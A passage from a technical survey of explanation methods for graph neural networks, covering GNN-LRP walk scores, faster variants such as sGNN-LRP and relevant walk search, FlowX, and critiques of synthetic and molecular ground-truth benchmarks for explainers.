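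Schnake and colleagues ran both tasks on several kinds of network. Their synthetic graphs each have 20 nodes and come in two classes, one with a few highly connected nodes and one with edges spread more evenly. The sentiment network is a GCN that takes a sentence's parse tree as input. SchNet predicts the energy and dipole moment of molecules. VGG-16 is an image classifier, which they treat as a GNN whose nodes are positions on a 14 × 14 grid.

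| Network and task | Node scores | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs (GIN), adding | 3.60 | **3.92** | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Synthetic graphs (GIN), removing | 3.20 | **2.85** | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Sentiment, adding | 19.58 | 20.05 | **20.23** | 15.27 |
| Sentiment, removing | 21.16 | **20.12** | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| SchNet dipole, adding | 0.87 | **1.09** | 1.01 | 0.38 |
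| SchNet dipole, removing | 0.40 | **0.26** | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16, adding | 13.18 | **14.04** | – | 7.90 |
| VGG-16, removing | 6.67 | **6.05** | – | 11.47 |

The node scores in the table are the walk scores summed by first node, so the comparison isolates the value of keeping whole walks. Walks did better than nodes in all 14 comparisons that Schnake and colleagues report. On networks that allow a positive γ, it did better than γ = 0 in all ten comparisons. On VGG-16, for example, it raised the adding score from 12.03 to 14.04. This supports using a positive γ, although the benchmark does not compare different positive values.

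Schnake and colleagues conclude that GNN-LRP is systematically the best method in the benchmark. That is slightly too strong, because GNNExplainer wins the adding task on the sentiment network by 20.23 to 20.05. GNN-LRP wins the other 11 comparisons between the two, but some are just as close, such as SchNet's energy predictions, where the adding scores are 10.47 and 10.41. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to tell which of the small differences would hold if the experiments were repeated.

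Their version of GNNExplainer also has a different goal. It looks for the edge mask that maximises the network's output, whereas Ying and colleagues' original looks for a small subgraph that keeps the original prediction likely. Maximising the output suits a task that rewards high outputs, which may be why their version did best on sentiment. The benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence about GNNExplainer as published. Like other removal tests, it also depends on how networks respond to partial graphs unlike those in their training data.

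### Words, molecules and images

Schnake and colleagues then used the walks to study what the networks had learned. The sentiment network classifies about 77% of test sentences correctly. In one sentence with mixed sentiment, walks over "the best movies" have positive relevance and walks over "boring pictures" negative relevance. The sentence also contains "didn't" and "like". A bag-of-words model, which ignores how words connect, counts "like" as positive, but the GNN does not.

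The walks also revealed mistakes. The network classified a sarcastic sentence as positive, and the strongest walks covered only phrases such as "more entertained", which are too short to capture the sarcasm. In another sentence, the network treated the name Hugh Grant as evidence of positive sentiment and Sandra Bullock as evidence of negative sentiment.

Each of these observations comes from a single sentence. To find systematic patterns, Schnake and colleagues averaged the walk scores over the whole dataset. The most positive walks contained words such as "brilliant" and "wonderfully", and the most negative included "dead weight" and "no more". The name "lewis" was also among the most positive. This supports the claim that the network is biased towards some names, but it does not confirm the effect of the two actors' names. Schnake and colleagues do not report swapping those names to see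 whether the prediction changed, which would have tested the effect directly.

They checked their main findings about SchNet on 1,000 molecules, defining energy so that molecules that are harder to break apart have more of it. In paracetamol, the bonds of the aromatic ring contributed positively to this energy and the regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Across the 1,000 molecules, the average contribution of a bond rose with its order, which agrees with chemistry because a double bond takes more energy to break than a single one. SchNet receives the distances between atoms as input, but not the bond types. Since higher-order bonds are usually shorter, it could have learned the pattern from length alone.

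The dipole moment gave a similar result. In paracetamol, the contributions changed gradually along the molecule, in line with its positive and negative poles. Schnake and colleagues then rescaled 1,000 molecules to the same length along their dipoles, corrected for the uneven density of atoms, and found that the average distribution of relevance also followed the poles. They also claimed, based on paracetamol alone, that walks over three edges dampen the contributions of walks over one edge.

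The finding about where VGG-16 combines features has the least support, because it rests on visual inspection of one image. Earlier work had shown that image classifiers sometimes recognise a dumbbell partly by the arm holding it. Schnake and colleagues traced walks through three successive blocks of layers for an image of an arm holding a dumbbell. The walks for the arm and the dumbbell stayed separate in the first two blocks, then converged on a point near the wrist in the third, which suggests that the network combines them into a single "dumbbell with arm" pattern at that stage.

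### Interactions between particles

In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (2025), Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to networks that predict the energy of simplified molecular systems, in which each bead replaces a group of atoms. According to the 2024 preprint, they grouped the walks by the beads visited, so that walks visiting two different beads give the contribution of a pair and walks visiting three give the contribution of a triple. Because the output is an energy, negative relevance means that an interaction stabilises the system.

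The contributions of triples were close to zero for methane but substantial for water, where walks without self-connections favoured angles of about 50 to 60 degrees between neighbouring molecules. Two network architectures showed the same pattern. Bonneau and colleagues then compared this with a separate model that allows only interactions between pairs. It reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles in water.

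That comparison is stronger evidence than agreement with a chemist's expectations, because the pair-only model does not use the explanation. The comparison directly shows that modeling water accurately requires triples, so an accurate network probably uses them. It does not confirm the relevance assigned to each triple.

Bonneau and colleagues also examined a model of NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids. They changed one amino acid at a time in the input, at two positions, and recomputed the walks. Replacing the leucine at position 30 with the larger phenylalanine weakened the whole central helix, as well as some contacts that did not involve the changed amino acid. Laboratory experiments had already shown that both positions help stabilise the protein, so the results agree with experiment but were not blind predictions.

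Esders and colleagues used walks to check whether two kinds of network, SchNet and PaiNN, follow four principles from chemistry. The networks followed three. For instance, the strength of an interaction depended on the types of atom, and two atoms at a given distance interacted differently depending on what else was nearby. The networks violated the fourth principle, that interactions between distant atoms should weaken as a power of distance.

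Networks that departed too far from the principles produced unstable molecular dynamics simulations, even when their errors in energy and force were very small. The walks helped reveal this fault, which the usual accuracy measures miss. This also connects the walk scores to how the networks behave in use, which a comparison with chemical theory alone cannot do.

### The number of walks

The original GNN-LRP scores each walk separately, so the computation it needs grows with the number of walks. The path A–B–C has 7 walks with one layer, 17 with two and 41 with three. Each extra layer multiplies the number by about 2.4, so ten layers would give 19,601 walks on this three-node graph.

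Schnake and colleagues avoided some of this computation for VGG-16 by recording only where a walk enters and leaves a block of layers. They also computed walks in the same pass for positions far enough apart not to interfere with each other. This reduced the work to about 49 backward passes per block, but it relies on the regular grid of an image.

Two later papers remove the exponential cost for two common uses of the walks. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (ICML 2022) does so for scoring a chosen subgraph, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (ICML 2023) does so for finding the strongest walks. Their arXiv listings date from May 2026.

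### Scoring a subgraph in one backward pass

For a two-layer network with one neuron per node, the sum over the walks inside a subgraph $S$ is

$$R_S = \sum_{m_0 \in S}\;\sum_{m_1 \in S}\;\sum_{m_2 \in S} T^{(0)}_{m_0 m_1}\, T^{(1)}_{m_1 m_2}\, r_{m_2}$$

Here $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the nodes of a walk, and $r_{m_2}$ is the relevance of node $m_2$ after the last layer. Each $T$ is the fraction of a receiving node's relevance that goes back to the sending node. The first fraction does not depend on $m_2$, so the distributive law allows us to move it outside the last sum:

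$$R_S = \sum_{m_0 \in S}\;\sum_{m_1 \in S} T^{(0)}_{m_0 m_1} \Big( \sum_{m_2 \in S} T^{(1)}_{m_1 m_2}\, r_{m_2} \Big)$$

The sum in brackets has one value for each $m_1$. All the walks that pass through the same node after the first layer share that value, so the method computes it once. Repeating the step for every layer gives the rule of the new method, sGNN-LRP:

$$r^{(l)}_{m} = \sum_{m' \in S} T^{(l)}_{m m'}\, r^{(l+1)}_{m'}$$

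With several neurons per node, $r$ becomes a vector and $T$ a matrix, but the rule is the same. It is called a sum-product algorithm because it alternates between multiplying by fractions and summing over nodes.

For the subgraph of A and B in the path, A has a relevance of 4 and B has 6 after the last layer, and the method drops C's 5.

1. **Second layer.** A's 4 consists of 1 from A and 3 from B. B's 6 consists of 1 from A, 3 from B and 2 from C. The method drops the 2 from C, which leaves A with 1 + 1 = 2 and B with 3 + 3 = 6.
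2. **First layer.** A's 2 goes entirely back to A. One third of B's 6 goes to A and two thirds go to C, because B's value of 3 came from A's 1 and C's 2. The method drops C's share, and A ends with 2 + 2 = 4.

The subgraph's relevance is therefore 4, the same as the sum of its four non-zero walks. Adding the node scores of A and B would give 5, because A's score includes the walk A→B→C, which leaves the subgraph.

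A single forward and backward pass computes a subgraph's relevance. The implementation is the same as for a single walk, except that it blocks the gradient only at nodes outside the subgraph. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the number of nodes in the subgraph.

For a subgraph of five nodes in a three-layer GIN, summing the walks took 224 milliseconds and sGNN-LRP took 4 milliseconds. With seven layers, the times were 142 seconds and 10 milliseconds. The two methods compute the same sum in a different order, so sGNN-LRP loses no accuracy.

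This makes node flipping practical on larger networks. Ordering 25 nodes one at a time takes 325 subgraph estimates, because the first step has 25 candidates, the second 24, and so on.

### Counting walks that leave the subgraph

The sum over internal walks estimates what a subgraph contributes by itself. It leaves out the subgraph's interactions with the rest of the graph, which would also disappear if the subgraph were removed. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution* therefore proposes a second score with a discount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Walks that stay inside the subgraph count in full, and walks that are partly outside have their relevance multiplied by $\alpha$ for each outside position. Walks entirely outside are excluded.

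For A and B in the path, the internal walks have a relevance of 4. Walks with one position outside add up to 5, and walks with two add up to 4:

$$R_\alpha = 4 + 5\alpha + 4\alpha^2$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this gives the original 4, the network's output on A and B alone. At $\alpha = 1$ it gives 13, the amount the output of 15 falls when A and B are removed. Raising $\alpha$ thus moves the score from what a subgraph can produce alone (sufficiency) to what the prediction would lose without it (necessity). At these two ends, the score matches the actual output or drop in output exactly only in simple cases like this one.

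The best discount depends on the data. On synthetic graphs of 25 nodes, each with a planted pattern of five nodes, a discount near 0 recovered the pattern best. The nodes outside the patterns were random, so walks through them held no useful information. On molecules and sentences, higher discounts sometimes worked better in node flipping.

With the best discount for each method, sGNN-LRP did better than three baselines, including GNNExplainer, in six of eight comparisons. This probably overstates its advantage in practice, because the discounts were chosen using the test results and the paper gives no way to choose one beforehand.

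### Searching for the strongest walks

A subgraph score is useful only to someone who already has a subgraph in mind. *Relevant Walk Search* finds the most relevant walks without scoring them all, by replacing the sum in sGNN-LRP with a maximum. The search works back from the output and keeps only the best continuation from each node, since switching to that continuation can improve any other walk that reaches the node. Engineers have long used this kind of algorithm, called max-product, to find the most probable sequence of hidden states behind a signal.

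To find the second-best walk, the search groups the remaining walks by the layer where they first differ from the best one, finds the best walk in each group, and takes the best of those. Repeating this gives the top walks in order, and the search can reuse most of its earlier calculations.

The method is exact for walks between single neurons. Some fractions are negative, and two negative fractions multiply to a positive one, so the best continuation at one point can become the worst after another step. The search therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance and continues down the list until it has found enough positive ones.

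Walks between nodes are harder to search because each one combines many neuron-level walks, and the best continuation can depend on which neurons the earlier part of the walk uses. Suppose that node B has two neurons. Through the first neuron, continuing to A is worth 4 and continuing to C is worth 0. Through the second, continuing to A is worth 0 and continuing to C is worth 3. A walk that reaches B through the second neuron should therefore continue to C. The approximate search, called AMP-ave, adds the values for both neurons with equal weight, so it always chooses A.

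The approximation works if the neurons of a node divide their relevance in similar proportions. *Relevant Walk Search* measured this similarity on four datasets and found an average above 0.8, where 1 means identical proportions. It also compared AMP-ave with exhaustive search on ten examples per dataset. AMP-ave performed well for γ of 0.2 or more but poorly for γ = 0, the setting for which the exact Taylor expansion holds.

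The largest test used a simulated epidemic. Each graph had 1,000 people, 2% of whom were infected at the start, and each carrier had a 60% chance of infecting each neighbour at every step. A GCN learned to predict who would be infected after four steps with 82.5% accuracy. A predictor given the exact rules of the simulation reached 83.1%. The five strongest walks included the actual chain of infection in 94.2% of cases, a higher rate than for two methods that built chains from separate edge scores.

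That figure assumes the network follows the chain through which the infection spread. The network's accuracy makes this likely but does not prove it, because the network is never given the chain and has to base its prediction on all the possible routes.

| Method | Small synthetic graph | Epidemic graph |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, strongest walk | 0.003 s | 0.137 s |
| AMP-ave, 25 strongest walks | 0.123 s | 1.217 s |
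| AMP-ave, 1,000 strongest walks | 2.574 s | 86.0 s |
| GNNExplainer | 0.371 s | 60.6 s |
| All walks | 15.9 s | over 10¹¹ s (estimate) |

Scoring every walk on the epidemic graph is estimated to take more than 3,000 years. AMP-ave is faster, but it returns only the strongest positive walks, so its explanation leaves out evidence against the prediction. In one mutation-causing molecule, the ten strongest walks picked out an NH₂ group attached to a carbon ring, a known cause of mutations. The full set of walks also showed that other carbons in the molecule counted against the prediction.

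### Scoring walks by removing connections

*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) scores the same walks, there called message flows, without propagating relevance. The method starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the change in the payoff when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. In FlowX, the players are the walks and the payoff is the network's output.

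A walk cannot be removed from a network on its own, because removing a connection in one layer also removes every other walk that uses it. FlowX therefore removes the connections one at a time in random order and divides each change in output equally among the walks just removed. It repeats this for 50 random orders and averages the results.

The equal division can credit the wrong walks. In the path, suppose FlowX first removes the second-layer connection from B to A. The output falls by 3, and the walks A→B→A, B→B→A and C→B→A disappear. FlowX gives each a score of 1, whereas their GNN-LRP scores are 1, 0 and 2. Other removal orders separate the walks better. But even though B starts at 0 and B→B→A contributes nothing, that walk still gets a positive average score, because no removal in this example can raise the output.

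In a second stage, FlowX learns how much weight to give removals made early or late in the order. It adds up the walk scores for each connection and turns the sums into a mask. It then trains the weights either to change the prediction by suppressing the important connections (the "necessary" version) or to preserve it by keeping them (the "sufficient" version). This stage makes FlowX similar to edge masking, although it still reports scores for walks.

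Gui and colleagues compared FlowX with ten other methods, including GNN-LRP, on nine datasets. They measured fidelity with Fid+, the change in output after removing the explanation, and Fid-, the change when only the explanation remains. FlowX's necessary version had the best Fid+ overall, and its sufficient version had the best Fid- on nearly every dataset. The two versions are trained on quantities close to these scores, which gives them an advantage over GNN-LRP. Gui and colleagues also converted every explanation to edge scores before comparing them, so the comparison does not test the walks themselves.

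One direct test of walks used simulated traffic maps, where the correct explanation is a set of routes through a congested junction. Edge scores can show that two roads lead in and two lead out, but not which entrance connects to which exit. Methods that score walks needed a smaller fraction of their candidates to find the routes than methods that score edges did. However, this measure favours walks, because a graph has many more walks than edges. For example, a 10-item explanation leaves out 99% of 1,000 candidate walks but only 75% of 40 candidate edges.

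A third comparison comes closer to isolating the benefit of walks. Gui and colleagues built a variant called FlowMask, which has the same training goal as GNNExplainer but learns a score for each walk instead of each edge. It did better than GNNExplainer on seven of the nine datasets for Fid+ and on six for Fid-. But FlowMask also masks each layer separately, which GNNExplainer does not, and this may explain some or all of the improvement. Comparing FlowMask with a mask that learns an independent score for each edge in each layer would have shown how much the walks add.

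FlowX also does not solve the problem of scale. It avoids a separate pass for each walk but still has to store scores for every walk.

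## When is a planted pattern a valid ground truth for an explanation?

Fidelity scores and node flipping measure how a network's output changes when parts of the graph are removed. They do not compare an explanation with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary trained network. Many researchers therefore build datasets in which they know which part of each graph determines the label, and check whether an explanation highlights that part.

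### From a planted pattern to a ground truth

Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer together with the usual method for planting a pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the steps. The evaluator chooses a small pattern, such as a house made of a square and a roof, and attaches it to a randomly generated graph. Depending on the dataset, the network has to predict where in the house a node sits or classify whole graphs. In BA2Motif, one of the most common datasets, each graph has either a house or a ring of five nodes attached, and the network has to tell which. The nodes and edges of the attached pattern are the ground truth, and an explainer scores well if it ranks them above the rest of the graph.

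For molecules, the pattern comes from chemistry. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, evaluators usually take the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the correct explanation.

Both kinds of benchmark depend on the inference that a network must have used the pattern if the label depends on the pattern and the network predicts the label accurately. This does not follow because, as with the coloured stars, the graphs may contain something else that correlates with the label, and the network could have used that instead.

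### Five ways the inference fails

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identified several pitfalls in this procedure, which Chaszczewicz summarises.

A planted pattern is not a valid ground truth for a class that the network predicts by default. For example, a network can solve BA2Motif by predicting "ring" unless it finds a house. For a graph with a ring, the prediction then comes from the last layer's bias, and no part of the graph supports it. An explainer that leaves the ring unmarked is correct, but the benchmark counts this as an error. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows this behavior in a graph network built from decision trees, which lets a person read its learned rules. On the task of telling houses from cycles, the network learned what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses".

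**Several sufficient patterns.** A house pattern has six edges, but a network needs only enough of them to distinguish the house from everything else in the data. Suppose it relies on the roof, a triangle of three edges. An explainer that correctly returns only the roof has a recall of 0.5 when scored against the whole house. The same problem arises when a molecule contains two toxic groups and either is enough to classify it as toxic. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) warns that comparing an explanation with only one of several valid answers can make a good explanation look weak.

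A planted pattern is a weak test of an explanation method if the pattern is easy to guess. When the node to classify belongs to the house, the house is also its immediate surroundings, so a method that always returned the nearest edges would score well without examining the network. So would personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often they are visited by a random walker that keeps jumping back to the starting node. Chaszczewicz reports that when Amara and colleagues tested such simple baselines on the early synthetic datasets in 2022, they almost always beat the published explainers.

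A network that is right 70% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50% has probably not learned to recognise the planted pattern reliably. An explanation that misses the pattern may then describe the network accurately.

Each node of the house also receives messages from any neighbours outside the house. In a GCN, the edge that joins the house to the random graph also raises a node's degree, which weakens the messages within the house. A faithful explanation would give some relevance to that edge, even though it lies outside the planted pattern.

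Easy guesses make a poor explainer score well, while the other four problems can make a good one score badly. A benchmark with both kinds of problem can rank explainers in almost any order.

### Infections, communities and negative evidence

Faber and colleagues still prefer a known ground truth to tests that delete parts of the graph, so they designed three new datasets to avoid the pitfalls.

The first, Infection, is a random graph in which 5% of the nodes are infected, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022). The network has to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the ground-truth explanation is the path between them. The evaluation discards any node with several shortest paths to avoid redundant explanations. Guessing the nearest edges also works poorly, because most of them lead away from the infected node.

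The filter removes many nodes. In a version with 5,000 nodes and 10,086 edges, *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) lists 1,057 nodes with a unique path for a two-layer network and 974 for a three-layer one. The nodes that remain may not be typical of those removed.

The ground-truth path is also only part of the evidence. To predict a distance of 2, a network has to find an infected node two steps away and establish that none is closer, but the path covers only the first of these. The class for nodes beyond the network's reach has no path, so a network can use it as a default.

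*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) tests explanations on simulated infections, in which a sick node infects its neighbours in one step unless the connection is "virtual" or the neighbour is immune. To explain why one healthy person becomes infected, LRP gave positive relevance to the sick neighbour and the non-virtual connection, and negative relevance to the fact that the person was not yet sick. It ignored another node because the network used max pooling, which passes on only the largest value. This omission can't be predicted from the simulation's rule, because it comes from how this network aggregates messages.

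The second dataset, Community, tests the detection of groups of nodes with many connections among themselves. The third tests negative evidence. The network has to predict whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. If a node has three blue neighbours and two red ones, the edges to the red neighbours count against the answer "blue", and a complete explanation has to show that.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* repeated the negative-evidence test with a perfectly accurate one-layer linear network that sums its messages and has no biases. GNNExplainer gave zero to the opposing edges, as the paper's analysis predicts, so a user could not tell them from irrelevant ones. In a two-class task, a user can find the opposing edges by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target, because it then keeps those edges instead.

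This is the strongest ground truth of the three because the network is simple enough to check. With one linear layer and no bias, each neighbour adds a fixed amount to the output, and anyone can read that amount from the weights.

Faber and colleagues tested GNNExplainer, several gradient methods, and PGMExplainer, which fits a simple probabilistic model to the network's responses. PGMExplainer did poorly, and no method did well on all three datasets.

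### When counting edges is enough

Fixing the evaluation does not help if the data allow a second way to predict the label. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found a second way in three of the four synthetic datasets they examined.

A network can classify every BA2Motif graph correctly from its average degree alone, without recognising the ring or house planted in it. Each graph has 25 nodes. A ring has five edges and a house has six, so graphs with a ring have 25 edges in total and graphs with a house have 26. The average degree is therefore 2 in every graph with a ring and 2.08 in every graph with a house.

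The same is true of BA2grid and GridHouse. In BA2grid, one class has a 3 × 3 grid attached and the other has nothing attached. In GridHouse, one class has both a grid and a house and the other has only one of them. In the remaining dataset, HouseColors, the label depends on the colour of the houses, and the average degrees of the two classes overlap completely.

Fontanesi and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset, and all reached perfect accuracy. Two were conventional networks with learned weights, a GIN and a graph convolution (GC). The third was a graph echo state network (GESN), which leaves its message-passing weights at carefully chosen random values. They then compared each network's explanations with two ground truths, the planted pattern and the set of nodes with a degree above 3, which raise the average degree.

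They used two explainers, integrated gradients (IG) and class activation mapping (CAM). CAM splits the class score into one contribution per node. It applies to networks that sum the final node vectors and pass the result through a linear layer. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that an explainer ranks a random node inside the ground truth above a random node outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

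| Network and dataset | CAM, planted pattern | CAM, high degree | IG, planted pattern | IG, high degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN, BA2grid | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GESN, BA2Motif | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GESN, GridHouse | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GIN, BA2grid | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA2Motif | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GIN, GridHouse | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
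| GC, BA2grid | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| GC, BA2Motif | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GC, GridHouse | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

For the GESN, both explainers match the degree rule almost perfectly on all three datasets, so a benchmark based on the planted pattern would have penalized correct explanations.

The results for the other two networks are less clear. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the GIN and the GC use the planted patterns. But on BA2Motif, both explainers' results for the GC match the degree rule better than the pattern. For the GIN on BA2grid and GridHouse, CAM's results match the pattern better, while those from integrated gradients match the degree rule better. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the integrated gradients scores to the method's use of gradients, which tend to be larger for well-connected nodes when the node features carry no information.

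This is plausible but circular, because they infer what a network learned from its explanations, and how good the explanations are depends on what it learned. One could instead test the network directly by adding edges to the random part of a graph with a ring until its average degree passes 2.08, and seeing whether the network changes its answer to "house".

### ShapeGGen: a generator with adjustable graphs

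In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) built a generator called ShapeGGen to address the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues had described. ShapeGGen is part of GraphXAI, a library for testing explainers.

ShapeGGen starts with many copies of a pattern, grows a small random graph around each one and connects these graphs. The standard version has 1,200 copies of a house pattern and more than 10,000 nodes. Every node has one or two houses touching its immediate neighbourhood, and the network predicts which. Each node also has 11 features, four of them correlated with its label. The user can vary the pattern, the size of the graph, the strength of the features and whether connected nodes tend to be similar.

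To handle multiple valid explanations, Agarwal and colleagues compare an explanation with each of them and keep the best score. They use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly chosen elements by the number that are in either the explanation or the ground truth. An explanation that finds one of two NO₂ groups in a molecule therefore gets full marks. But if the network uses both groups and the evaluator has listed them only separately, an explanation that includes all six atoms scores only 3/6 = 0.5. The method works only if the list includes every combination a network might use.

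Agarwal and colleagues state that ShapeGGen's ground truths avoid redundant explanations, weak predictors and trivial answers. Its design leaves three gaps:

- **Features.** Four features carry information about the label, so a network can use them instead of counting houses. The separate ground truth for features marks these four as important, but nothing shows how much a given network relies on features and how much on houses.
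- **A default class.** Every node has at least one house nearby, so finding one tells the network nothing. It only needs to look for a second house and can answer "one" by default.
- **Surplus evidence.** The label depends on houses that touch a node's immediate neighbourhood. The ground truth, however, marks the parts of all houses within the network's full reach, which is three steps in the standard version. It can therefore include a house that has no effect on the label.

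Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers. SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected subgraph, was 146% more accurate than the other methods on average across the ShapeGGen datasets. No method did well on every measure. For feature explanations, the most faithful method scored only 0.001 better than a random choice.

The ranking also did not hold on the three molecular datasets in the same study, where Chaszczewicz notes that gradient methods did best. Either the explainers suit different kinds of graph, or the ground truths differ in how well they match what the networks learned, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

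### Patterns mined from real molecules

Synthetic shapes are more regular than the patterns in real graphs, and experts have annotated only a few real datasets. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) automatically produce annotated datasets from real molecules in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*.

The planted patterns are defined using Weisfeiler–Leman refinement, a procedure for comparing graphs. Every node starts with a colour, here the type of atom. In each round, the node gets a new colour that encodes its neighbours' current colours. If all three nodes of the path A–B–C start with the same colour, B's colour differs from that of A and C after one round, because B has two neighbours and they have one each. After three rounds, a node's colour describes its neighbourhood up to three steps away. Message-passing networks cannot distinguish graphs that this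 procedure cannot distinguish, so they can in principle learn a pattern defined by a colour.

The method then takes an existing dataset with two classes and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the colours of all nodes in all graphs.
2. Find colours that are much more common in one class than in the other.
3. Choose one colour as the pattern, or one for each class.
4. Discard every graph that breaks the rule, so that the chosen colours separate the remaining graphs perfectly.
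5. Mark the nodes in the corresponding neighbourhoods as the ground truth.

Fontanesi and colleagues publish 15 such datasets of 901 to 5,872 molecules each, and the means to generate more than 2,000 others. They trained a GIN on each of the 15, and the models' F1 scores on test molecules ranged from 0.919 to 1.000. Scores this high largely rule out weak models and unlearnable patterns.

Ten of the datasets that Fontanesi and colleagues use have a pattern for only one class, so a network can predict the other class by default whenever the pattern is missing. They sensibly score explanations only for the class with the pattern. The other five datasets have a pattern for each class, but each graph contains exactly one of the two, so a network still needs to detect only one pattern and can treat the other class as the default.

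On the dataset "charlie", the network that Fontanesi and colleagues selected classifies every test molecule correctly, although it cannot recognise the full pattern for class 1. That pattern is a neighbourhood of three steps, and the network has only one layer, so no node receives information from three steps away. The pattern for class 0 is a single type of atom, and checking for that atom would be enough to tell the classes apart.

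The explanation scores fit this account. Integrated gradients scored a perfect 1.000 for class 0 but 0.406 for class 1, which is worse than guessing. The ground truth for class 1 is probably wrong for this network, although the average of the two scores would make integrated gradients look like a mediocre explainer.

The procedure also does not rule out redundancy. It ensures that the chosen colour separates the classes, but does not check whether another colour, or a smaller part of the same neighbourhood, also separates them.

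CAM did best on 13 of the 15 datasets. In a test of average ranks, it was the only method significantly better than random scores; GNNExplainer and integrated gradients were not. Fontanesi and colleagues calculate that a comparison needs at least seven datasets before differences between explainers reach significance at the 1% level, but many papers use fewer.

### B-XAIC: what to expect when there is nothing to find

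If a network has to detect boron and a molecule contains none, the explanation should not single out any atom. Most benchmarks skip such cases. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) includes them by defining two kinds of ground truth. In a subgraph explanation, certain atoms or bonds matter, and a method should rank them above the rest. In a null explanation, none matters more than the others, and a method should give no atom or bond an unusually high or low score.

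The dataset contains 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and has seven yes-or-no tasks. Three are to detect boron, phosphorus and any halogen, respectively. Another is to detect indole, a pair of fused rings, and a fifth is to detect any of the PAINS, a list of patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

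The table shows results for a GIN, averaged over the tasks. The null columns give the share of cases in which nothing stood out, and the pattern columns give the AUROC.

| Method | Atoms, null | Atoms, pattern | Bonds, null | Bonds, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
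| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Guided backpropagation and saliency, both gradient-based methods, find the patterns best but often highlight something in molecules that contain no pattern. GNNExplainer does this less often, but its pattern scores are close to chance. A benchmark that tested only molecules containing the pattern would not have revealed this trade-off.

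GraphMask also finds patterns no better than guessing would. However, the results list it as GraphMaskExplainer, the name of the altered PyTorch Geometric version, so the scores may not apply to GraphMask as published.

Null explanations address the default class directly. If a network predicts "no boron" because of its bias, the explanation should be uniform, and the benchmark scores a uniform explanation as correct. But a network might reach the same prediction by adding up small amounts of evidence against boron, more from some atoms than from others. A faithful explanation would then be uneven, and the benchmark would score it as wrong.

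Redundancy also remains. A molecule with two halogen atoms needs only one for a positive label, yet the ground truth marks both.

Weak models are a problem for at least one task. Proszewska and colleagues write that the GIN's F1 exceeds 98% on every task, but they report 92.9% for PAINS and 93.0% for large rings. Only 5.5% of the molecules have a large ring. If the F1 score is averaged over the two classes, weighted by size, a network that always predicted "no large ring" would get about 92%. Three other networks in the study score 91.6% on this task, which suggests that they always make that prediction. The GIN scores barely higher, so there is little reason to expect its explanations to mark large rings.

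The single-atom tasks have the most reliable ground truth. The GIN's F1 for boron is 99.96%, which a network probably could not reach without detecting the atom. A network has many more ways to predict a ring count without detecting the rings, such as estimating it from the numbers of atoms and bonds. All the methods performed best on the single-atom tasks and worst on the ring tasks. Proszewska and colleagues suggest that message passing spreads information among neighbouring atoms, which makes that information hard to locate. They also acknowledge that a low score may mean that the network did not learn the intended pattern.

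### What a ground truth for walks would need

None of these three benchmarks tests GNN-LRP, and their ground truths could not test it fully because they mark only nodes or edges, while a walk also specifies the order and layer of each step.

A ground truth made of edges can miss which walk produced the output. Suppose the path A–B–C from earlier has A starting at 1, B at 0 and C at 2, with the edge A–B coloured red and the edge B–C blue. The weights are set by hand so that the first layer passes messages only along red edges, the second only along blue ones, and no node keeps its own value. A's 1 travels to B in the first layer and to C in the second. C's 2 is lost in the first layer because C's only edge is blue. The output is 1, and all of it comes from the walk A→B→C. A ground truth made of edges would contain both edges, so it would give full marks to an explanation that credited C→B→A.

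Infection paths come closer to specifying a walk because they have a direction, but they do not specify the layers in which the signal moves. Suppose an infected node is two steps away and the network has four layers with self-connections. The signal has to move in two layers and stay in place in the other two, which gives six possible walks along the same path. The network may use one of these walks or all six, and the task does not determine which.

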